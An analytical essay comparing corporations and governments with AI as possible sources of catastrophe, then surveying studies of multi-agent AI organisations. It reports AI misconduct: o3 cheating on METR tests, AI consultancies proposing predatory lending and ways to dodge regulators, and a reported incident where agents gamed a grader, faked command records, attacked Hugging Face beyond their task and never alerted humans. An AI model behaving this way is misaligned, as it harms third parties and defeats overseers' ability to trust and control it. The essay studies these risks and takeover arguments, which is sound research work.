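One could also accept the conclusion for both corporations and AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* suggested that people terrified of AI might find corporations almost as frightening. But those people would still have to explain why corporations have existed for centuries without causing the predicted catastrophe.

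### Superhuman at what?

Groups often do outperform individuals. AI Impacts lists experiments going back a century. In 1924 Kate Gordon found that the average of several people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved far more of them, likely in part because members caught one another's mistakes. But adding members doesn't always help. In a 1952 experiment by Donald Taylor and William Faust using the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

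Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that whether size helps depends on how well the work divides among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than send its best player. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against the rest of the world, though more than 50,000 people helped choose the world's moves.

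The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a *quality* superintelligence thinks better than any human. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, places corporations closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company could not write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. Einstein discovered general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

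Hiring more people cannot make up for speed when some steps must be done in order. Suppose a project would take one person 100 months, including 20 months of such steps. A thousand people could finish the other 80 months' work in a few days, but the project would still take just over 20 months. A single worker ten times as fast would finish it in ten months.

Quality is almost as hard to increase by hiring. Suppose every employee proposes a strategy, and the proposals' true merit follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten proposals will score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of 10,000 about 89. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The company also has to recognise the best proposal. If its managers' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true merit, the proposal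 they pick from 1,000 will score about 66 on average, roughly what perfect judges would get from ten. A machine whose ordinary proposals scored 90 would do better than the hypothetical company typically could even with 10,000 employees and perfect judges.

These calculations may understate what companies can do. A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that a company's evolved structure could make it more intelligent in ways that parallel work does not. An airline's checklists, for example, contain lessons from accidents that no current employee remembers, although they do not make the airline think faster.

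In 2022, "not smart enough" described AI at least as well as it described companies. Since 2016, machines had played Go better than any human, but general-purpose language models still made basic mistakes in arithmetic. Grace was writing about future systems, so her critics were relying on differences between AI and companies that had not yet appeared.

Some of these capabilities have now appeared. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the AI was more persuasive than coached debaters because of its speed and volume. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since moved on to open research problems. They can also work alone for longer. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025, it estimated that the best models could complete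 tasks of about an hour half the time, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have gone well beyond an hour.

However, these tests favour tidy problems with answers that a program can check. When METR examined a model's work on 18 programming tasks in 2025, the work passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes. Speed also helps less where thinking is not the main cause of delay. Medical researchers, for instance, have to wait for patients to recover or die. Grace describes one possible future in which science advances rapidly only where thinking was the bottleneck, although she guesses that machines have a lot of room to surpass people.

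### How single-minded a system has to be

Much of the fear of AI concerns a *utility maximiser*, a system that ranks all outcomes consistently and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such a system would have a reason to seize anything that gave it even a little more influence over the outcome. Grace objects that a system can push towards a goal without being a utility maximiser, and calls such systems pseudo-agents. She describes a range from a thermostat, through one that also opens the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An AI could make plans and forecasts, like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains.

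Companies differ considerably from the mining empire. Arbital observes that a company's strategy is usually less intelligent than its cleverest employee, and that its share price often falls when it announces a foolish decision, which means that outsiders could see the mistake. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she fears prosecution, or neglect a competitor because she is lazy. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the answers would embarrass managers. We would expect such behaviour from the coalition that Cyert and March described, whose members want different things.

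In 2022 Grace guessed that training produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a maximiser. The evidence since then is mixed. In METR's tests, o3 cheated often on one set of tasks and hardly ever on another, which does not look like the consistent pursuit of a high score. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and was easily talked into discounts. In a second trial that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

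A more worrying case followed in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model against about 30 organisations. By the company's estimate, which nobody outside it could check, the model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack. This is a high degree of autonomy, although people still chose the targets. The model's output also included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

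Customers may not want a perfect maximiser. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and that people who buy AI have the same reason to avoid unpleasant surprises. This should discourage the development of ruthless systems when the harm falls on the buyer, but less so when it falls on others, as Grace acknowledges. Volkswagen's managers, for example, chose a solution that polluted the air for people who had never bought its cars.

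The typical system may not be the one that matters, either. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post observed that most steppe nomads were probably safe neighbours for a Chinese person of the early eleventh century, but a single dangerous one could be enough to cause disaster. Similarly, an economy full of mild pseudo-agents would be reassuring only if they could stop a dangerous one.

### Why a company does not try to take over

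Even a perfectly coherent company would probably not try to take over the world, because it would expect to fail. Grace uses her own goal of finding romance as an example. Controlling the universe would help somewhat, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. She also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share within the law. In her scenario, people buy a huge quantity of goods from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing them is never the systems' best strategy.

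Suppose a company is worth 100 if it carries on trading, 1,000 if it seizes control of everything, and nothing if it tries and fails. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%, and for any real company the chance is close to zero. For a system with the same goal and a 50% chance, an attempt would have an expected value of 500, compared with 100 for carrying on trading. The company's good behaviour therefore reflects its opportunities as well as its goals, so it is a poor guide to what a much more powerful system with the same goals would do.

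Grace nearly concedes this. She argues that an AI's values need not match ours exactly, because many people with bad values behave acceptably when it is in their interests, and an AI might too. But she adds that incentives can probably keep a narrower range of values in check in more capable creatures.

The people who run a company have further reasons for restraint. Arbital gives the example of a company having a rival's chief executive assassinated. The people who arranged the murder would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. Some goals would also be repugnant to everybody involved. Tobacco companies sold a lethal product for decades, but their directors would presumably have refused to pursue a goal that meant killing everyone, including themselves, as the paperclip-making AI in Bostrom's thought experiment does. A company also needs its employees' labour, which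 gives them some power over it.

An AI has no such built-in aversion unless training supplies one. Grace is fairly hopeful that training can. She compares human values to human faces, which also look wrong if a feature such as the nose is missing. Image generators learned faces from examples and very rarely leave out the nose, so a model might learn values equally well. Her critics reply that producing a typical face differs from finding the best possible outcome. A system that searches for whatever scores highest on a learned measure of value tends to find the places where the measure is wrong. They also distinguish knowing what people value from caring about it. METR's conversations with o3 support this distinction, because the model cheated even though it could say that users would not want it to.

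### Capability that keeps rising

Some of Grace's critics accept her demand and rewrite the argument. They drop the idea of a system slightly cleverer than a person, along with any claim about utility maximisation. Their version runs roughly as follows:

1. People want results that are very hard to achieve, such as a cure for every disease, or victory over a competitor who also has AI.
2. They will therefore keep building more capable AI for as long as they can.
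3. A system that reliably achieves very hard things will find methods that nobody foresaw, and many such methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.
4. At some point AI systems will be able to overpower humanity.
5. If nobody has learned by then how to make such systems safe, people will lose control.

The argument stops applying to companies at the fourth step. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or one in every 4,000 people worldwide. As a company grows, it also has to put more effort into coordinating people with different aims. Neither limit obviously applies to software, which its owner can copy for the price of the computers that run it.

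The new version meets Grace's demand, but unlike the old one, it needs evidence for the fourth step. Grace gives reasons for caution about how much intelligence a takeover would require. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most human power comes from what societies have accumulated rather than from individual brains. About a hundred thousand people spent several years building the first atomic bombs, so we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one of them to do better on its own. The risk depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. They probably could not take over if together they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations.

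The capability an AI would need to overpower the world may also rise. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than an ancient one, yet no lone soldier has conquered a country, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Similarly, a machine that could overpower the world of 2022 might fail against a later world that used AI to defend itself. Coups do happen, but only when many soldiers act together, so much depends on whether the AI systems guarding people would side with those people or with the AI systems they were guarding against. If both were copies of one model, they might well make the same choice.

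Arbital adds that an AI could improve itself in ways that a company cannot. A company consists mostly of human brains, which it cannot redesign, and its attempts to reorganise tend to produce more bureaucracy. An AI could rewrite its own algorithms, and if the improved version was better at making improvements, the process might accelerate until the AI was far ahead of every competitor.

Whether this happens depends on the strength of the feedback. If an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total never exceeds 20%. If each improvement is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total approaches 100%. If each is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Grace makes the same objection without the numbers, arguing that technology already helps to improve technology, so a prediction of doom needs evidence that the loop is fast.

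In 2022 there was little sign of such a loop. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system based on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's own training time by 1%. This is a real but small case of AI improving AI. But in a METR experiment that year, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. Companies now use much better tools than those of early 2025 throughout their own research. However, most claims about how much faster this makes them come from the companies themselves, and the programmers' mistake is a reason not to rely on impressions.

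People could also lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. They might still legally own everything but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from an economy run by AI systems. The record of companies is more relevant to this gradual loss than to a sudden takeover. Companies already outwit their customers and lobby their regulators, yet most people are far better off than they would be without them. More capable AI systems could continue to benefit people, or the benefits could turn into losses once those systems pursued the same proxies hard enough.

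### Governments

Another reply to Grace is that the right comparison is with governments, since they are more powerful than companies and the greatest danger from AI would presumably come from the most powerful systems. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post had similarly remarked that singling out corporations takes a good deal of motivated reasoning.

The record of governments is much worse. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Governments have also built enough nuclear weapons to destroy many of the world's cities, and have come close to using them by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly decided it was false.

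Governments have also spread vaccination and abolished slavery, which would count in any assessment of their value. But the reply depends only on the claim that more powerful organisations can cause greater disasters. The historical record supports that claim, and so supports treating capability as the difference that matters. However, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, and other states and their own citizens have stopped even the most ambitious ones.

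Another reason companies look harmless is that governments do not let them keep nuclear weapons, or armies large enough to challenge the state. Britain once did allow a company an army. By 1803 the East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain itself. With ordinary commercial aims and this unusual power, it went on to rule most of India. The history of companies is therefore less reassuring than Grace's comparison suggests, although the British government was strong enough to take over from the company in 1858.

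### What the AI argument has to add

Grace has refuted one version of the case for catastrophe, which claims that any goal-directed system will take control of the future if it has the wrong goals and is smarter than an individual human. Companies meet all three conditions, at least on the work that suits them, and they have not taken control.

She has not refuted the version in which AI becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined, because no company has ever been in that position. Arguing from companies to such a system assumes that this difference in capability doesn't matter. Arbital rejects the inference that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations, on the grounds that having a precedent does not make something harmless.

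Of the three differences Grace expected, capability therefore explains the most. Lack of coherence is probably part of the reason companies have been manageable, but a system can be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser, as the East India Company was. The fact that companies consist of humans explains a good deal about which goals they will never adopt. This difference is a reason for concern about AI only if training fails to instil similar limits, and that claim needs its own evidence.

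How much the example of companies should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on what she already believed. Suppose she gave each of Grace's three steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, and so put the chance of catastrophe at 51%. If she had thought that being cleverer than a person was enough for a takeover, she must now also assume that AI will come to exceed everyone else's combined power before people can control it. If she gives that a 50% chance, her estimate falls to about 26%. But if she had always meant this by "superhuman", her estimate should hardly change.

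Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The comparison with companies supports that doubt better than it supports dismissing the risk. It removes an argument that seemed to make catastrophe almost certain, but people still have to forecast how capable AI will become and how well it can be controlled, and informed people can differ widely on both.

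One can test whether capability is what separates the two cases by imagining a company that can add a million skilled workers overnight by renting computers. These workers are a hundred times faster than people, never resign, and share a single set of aims. Most people who are relaxed about Walmart would worry about this company, even if it had the same goal of selling more groceries.

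## How organisations made of AI agents behave

Developers already build small organisations entirely out of AI agents, though none is as powerful as that imaginary grocer. An *AI organisation* consists of several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Each agent is usually a language model with a prompt that assigns it a role, such as project manager or cost analyst. Such an organisation might fail because it divides work and filters bad news, as firms do, or because training gave its agents the wrong goals, as it does with models.

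### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves as well in an organisation as it does alone. Several of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published document called a constitution. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an organisation built from the same model. In each task, the most profitable answer would harm somebody.

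Ten of the tasks were for a simulated consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The researchers based each client's request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a regional bank wants to earn more from lending. The mortgage lender Countrywide had done this by steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans, and paid $335 million for it. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain any difference between its proposals and the consultancy's. Another language model graded each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the constitution. The researchers called the second grade the ethics score.

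The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents, who approved one another's code. One task was to write a program that recommended the news articles likely to get the most views, from a collection in which false stories were more popular on average. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the programs and counted the false stories they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed.

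With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. On the bank's request, the single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's alignment blog that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested a financial health programme instead. The organisation proposed finding customers in poor districts and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and it added a plan to attract less scrutiny from regulators.

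Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers removed all the refusals, the ethics gap only fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, leaving about 78% of it. They also asked crowdworkers, who were not ethicists, to rate 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. The crowdworkers gave the organisations 0.38 on average and the single agents 0.72. The grading model's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction.

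The organisation gave the bank what it asked for. In this case it was more aligned with its client than the single agent was, but less aligned with Anthropic. It was more like Purdue Pharma, which served its shareholders at the public's expense, than like a machine that disobeys its owner.

### How constraints disappear

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the division of labour had narrowed what each agent considered. A manager splits a task into parts, and any constraint it leaves out of a part tends to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that searched the web or projected revenue did not. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while 37 of the 50 organisations relied on a language model alone.

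Objections also failed to spread. Agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, and then left the senders off later emails. They did the same to agents that refused to take part, so the final proposal drew mainly on the agents that were willing. This kind of selection doesn't require changing an objector's mind. It works much as it did when drug companies kept funding the researchers whose methods made their products look good. Shen and colleagues call it a coordination failure, which is right if the aim is to follow the constitution, but the agents coordinated fairly well if the aim is to please the client.

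In the software teams, reviewers deferred to their colleagues instead of ignoring them. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking articles to approve it. The ranking agent had already written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

None of this requires deception. An agent that searches the web without considering the borrowers is not trying to make anyone believe something false. The plan for regulators comes closer to deception, because it would work by giving them a favourable picture of the loans.

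### Newer models and other companies' models

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows how much higher or lower an organisation scored than a single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
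| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

The ethics gap nearly closed in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. On the news task, the gap stayed the same because the newer model improved single agents and organisations equally, by about 0.21. Where the gap nearly closed, most of the organisation's business advantage disappeared too. Much of that advantage probably came from the harmful choices, since the researchers had designed the tasks to make harm profitable.

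Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models had no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations achieved less than a single agent. Since OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded OpenAI's models against the company's published rules. They found differences in only some scenarios, including the one about the bank's loans.

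The organisation's structure mattered much less than the model. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, each with three to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without a boss. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had the largest effect on how ethically the consultancy behaved.

These results show that an organisation built from a model can behave badly even if the model behaves well on its own. They come from 2025 models and don't establish that organisations generally behave worse than the models do alone.

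### Facts that get lost

An AI organisation can also mislead people about what has happened. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company run by five agents. One of its customers had suffered an outage long enough to be owed a credit. The finance agent blamed "release timing" and did not mention that somebody had decided to hold back an approval. The engineering agent repeated this account in its own terms, and the operations agent updated the official record from engineering's version. The billing system then showed the outage ending too early. Decisive evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario kept the record accurate.

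The record became false through a series of small omissions, much as the head office's picture of its projects did. This looks like error rather than deception, because agents protecting the company should have distorted the record more when its leaders pressed them, and that pressure made no apparent difference. However, the blogger found this scenario only after several others in which the agents had behaved well, including some with an obvious temptation to cover something up. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

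Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others did not, and together these favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Over 400 trials per model, groups using most models chose correctly 17–36% of the time, while groups using Mythos 5, the best model in the test, did so about 85% of the time.

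Psychologists have found the same weakness in human groups since the 1980s. One reason could apply equally to people and software. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. The discussion then favours what everyone already knew, even though nobody is hiding anything.

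### Conformity and group size

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging any facts. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents that chose between two opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, told it what all the others currently thought, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula gave a good fit in almost every case:

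*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*)))

Here *P* is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion, and *m* is that opinion's lead in the group, from −1 if nobody else holds it to 1 if everybody does. *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group of 50, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group tends to drift towards it. But if only five of the 50 hold that opinion at the start, the chance falls to 6%. This is less than the 10% who already hold it, so its share shrinks, and the group stays with a view that its members would not have reached from an even start. With a stronger bias (*h* = 0.5), the chance would be 23%, and the first opinion would recover.

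The researchers observed both outcomes with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Evenly divided groups consistently settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 45 of 50 agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewables. According to the formula, a group of Gemma agents could get stuck on the side opposite to their bias for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

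A group of agents can keep an opinion it was pressured into even after the pressure is removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. They warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could do this, but 35 is a large number relative to 50. They call a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite of its usual opinion, which need not conflict with what any principal wants. Their agents also had little information besides the others' votes, so agents with evidence to weigh might conform less.

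*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how behaviour changes with group size. In the game, two agents at a time each chose one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The researchers tried 11 pairs of words with four models.

Playing the game could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents already had, or create one where they had none. Agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Individual agents had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his" on all four models, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

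In small groups, early luck often decided which word the agents settled on. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study such large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible situation, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

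Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between individual and collective preferences, not a conflict with human values. Which word a group of agents prefers hardly matters, but a developer who tests ten agents before releasing a thousand should worry that the larger group may settle on something the smaller one rarely chose.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents formed without anyone designing it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by exploiting a particular flaw, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, which became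 a message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Over five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

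The agents appeared to be aiming for a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of their effort on making a cheat look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, 97 cited getting access to the grader, or information about it, as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The researchers did not have time to check this analysis closely.

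OpenAI had not set up such a grader, and the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* cites OpenAI's account that none of the agents' work improved their scores.

The agents divided this work much as a company would. One of them handed out hundreds of jobs, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. It had taken over research notes from the board's founder, an agent with far less computing budget left. The agents set up personal mailboxes, named owners for shared files and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group introduced digital signatures. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and recruiters pressured those that hesitated. The rules did not always work, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then took silence as consent.

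The agents coordinated well towards a goal that OpenAI did not want, so poor coordination does not explain the attack. METR could not tell whether the organising helped the agents more than it distracted them. Copies of a model do not automatically cooperate. When Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they sabotaged one another and disguised their own software to protect it. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or never ended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably cooperated because they were all trying to fool the same grader.

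The agents also tried to deceive. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked records of commands, though all the fakes METR found were small trials. The agents were developing these fakes to convince a grader that they had passed honestly. This fits the functional definition of deception, even though the grader did not exist. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people, but a few agents described malicious uploads to Hugging Face as harmless tests.

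Few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. When an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

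No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which copies of one model were likely to stay silent together. But the agents also had no obvious way to reach anyone, and some gave this as their reason.

METR's researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out. ITWeb reports that the agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July, when the company's monitoring flagged them.

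### Resemblance to human organisations

Shen and colleagues write that their agents' failures mirror those of human organisations. They cite research on such organisations but did not give their tasks to human consultants. The Countrywide case shows that people can arrive at a similar lending policy, but not that they do so in the same way. Anthropic's test of groups with private facts is better evidence for a parallel, because psychologists have given people the same kind of task and seen the same result.

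Shen and colleagues also suggest that each agent assumes ethics is somebody else's job, which social psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear a stranger having a seizure. 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. A similar test for AI would keep an agent's role the same and change only how many colleagues it believed it had. Shen and colleagues found that the size of the consultancy made little difference to its ethics, which is weak evidence against diffusion of responsibility as the explanation.

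Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face decided that reporting a problem was not their task, which sounds like diffusion of responsibility. The agent that continued because its peers were doing it showed something closer to conformity. It took their behaviour as a reason to join in and did not expect them to deal with the problem.

The vetoes and mailboxes are weaker evidence than they seem, because language models learn from human writing, including many office emails, and may use an organisation's vocabulary without sharing the causes of its behaviour. Still, METR thinks that two agents invented mailboxes independently, one of them because the board had become too crowded to read, which is similar to why people adopted them.

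The clearest difference from human staff is how alike the agents are. They can all make the same mistake at once, which a company's employees rarely do. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a system for running jobs all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million.

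The agents also had no careers, salaries or fear of a boss, yet they still sidelined objectors and passed on incomplete accounts. Such failures do not require human motives, and the experiments suggest that dividing up the work can sometimes be enough to cause them. The single agents had learned from the same human writing and mostly behaved better, which counts against the explanation that the agents were imitating that writing. But a model might behave like a narrow-minded finance controller because its prompt gave it the role of finance controller.

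## Whether restraints on institutions would work on AI

People who work for companies and ministries fear losing their money, jobs or freedom, and societies have built contracts, fines and audits around that fear. Institutions also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can withdraw their help. Nobody could have fined or imprisoned the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whether the same restraints could work on an AI system depends on why each one works on people.

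### Gaps in contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who likened badly specified rewards to incomplete contracts, also explain why human workers respect terms that nobody wrote down. They compare a worker and a robot who are each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because it loses nothing by breaking it. The worker walks round the vase because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule against breaking things would not solve the robot's problem, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for injured patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult a society's norms, instead of systems with one community's values built in.

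They wrote this in 2018, when no machine could have discussed the vase sensibly. Today's models can identify much of what people would object to, but that ability alone does not give them the worker's reasons to avoid it, as o3's cheating in METR's tests showed.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that ordinary incentives may not supply those reasons either. A share of the profits motivates managers because they want money, whereas an AI system pursues whatever its developers have trained it to pursue. Developers could try to make it want money of its own, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, not disloyalty. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policies needs better information, not a bonus. Incompetence explains many everyday errors, but not the attack on Hugging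 Face, where many agents noted that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

Incentives might still reveal something about a system's aims. A degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing, as long as able people find it easier to complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human approval could work similarly. An aligned system loses little by asking, because people will usually choose what it would have chosen anyway, but a misaligned system loses more. They also note that a clever system could exploit this by asking often about harmless decisions and never about those where it expects a refusal.

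### Are cleverer agents worse?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which machines pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing he knew of in the large literature on principals and agents supports this fear.

A simple model shows why. An owner hires a manager for a project that earns 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80% of the time if she works hard and 40% of the time if she does not, and hard work costs her the equivalent of 10. The owner sees only the result and cannot fine her. A bonus *b* for success makes hard work worthwhile if

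0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

so the bonus must be at least 25. On average she receives 20 for effort that costs her 10. The other 10 is an *agency rent*, which she earns because the owner cannot watch her. If the owner hires an abler manager, who succeeds 90% of the time when she works hard, the necessary bonus falls to 20 and the rent to 8. The owner's average profit rises from 60 to 72.

Hanson notes that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. Hidden information, noisy results and coordination among agents all make agency problems worse, but economists have not found that greater intelligence does. He doubts that a 12-year-old monarch would do better with less capable advisers. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show that it is.

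Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted several economists and concluded in 2020 that principal-agent theory provides little evidence either way. Its models nearly always assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose a manager can transfer the owner's whole estate to herself, and the owner has never thought of this. The model would show that the owner is ruined, but it can't show whether such an option exists, because the modeller assumed it. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, but the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thought this might not be true of advanced AI. Christiano told them that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. AI systems could accumulate what they earn and later use it against people, by which time the models would no longer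 describe their situation.

Hanson answered that real employers often do not know what their agents can do, so a theory that left this out would already have failed to explain ordinary life. That seems fair for ordinary losses, but an AI might be able to take everything its employer owns, which most employees cannot do.

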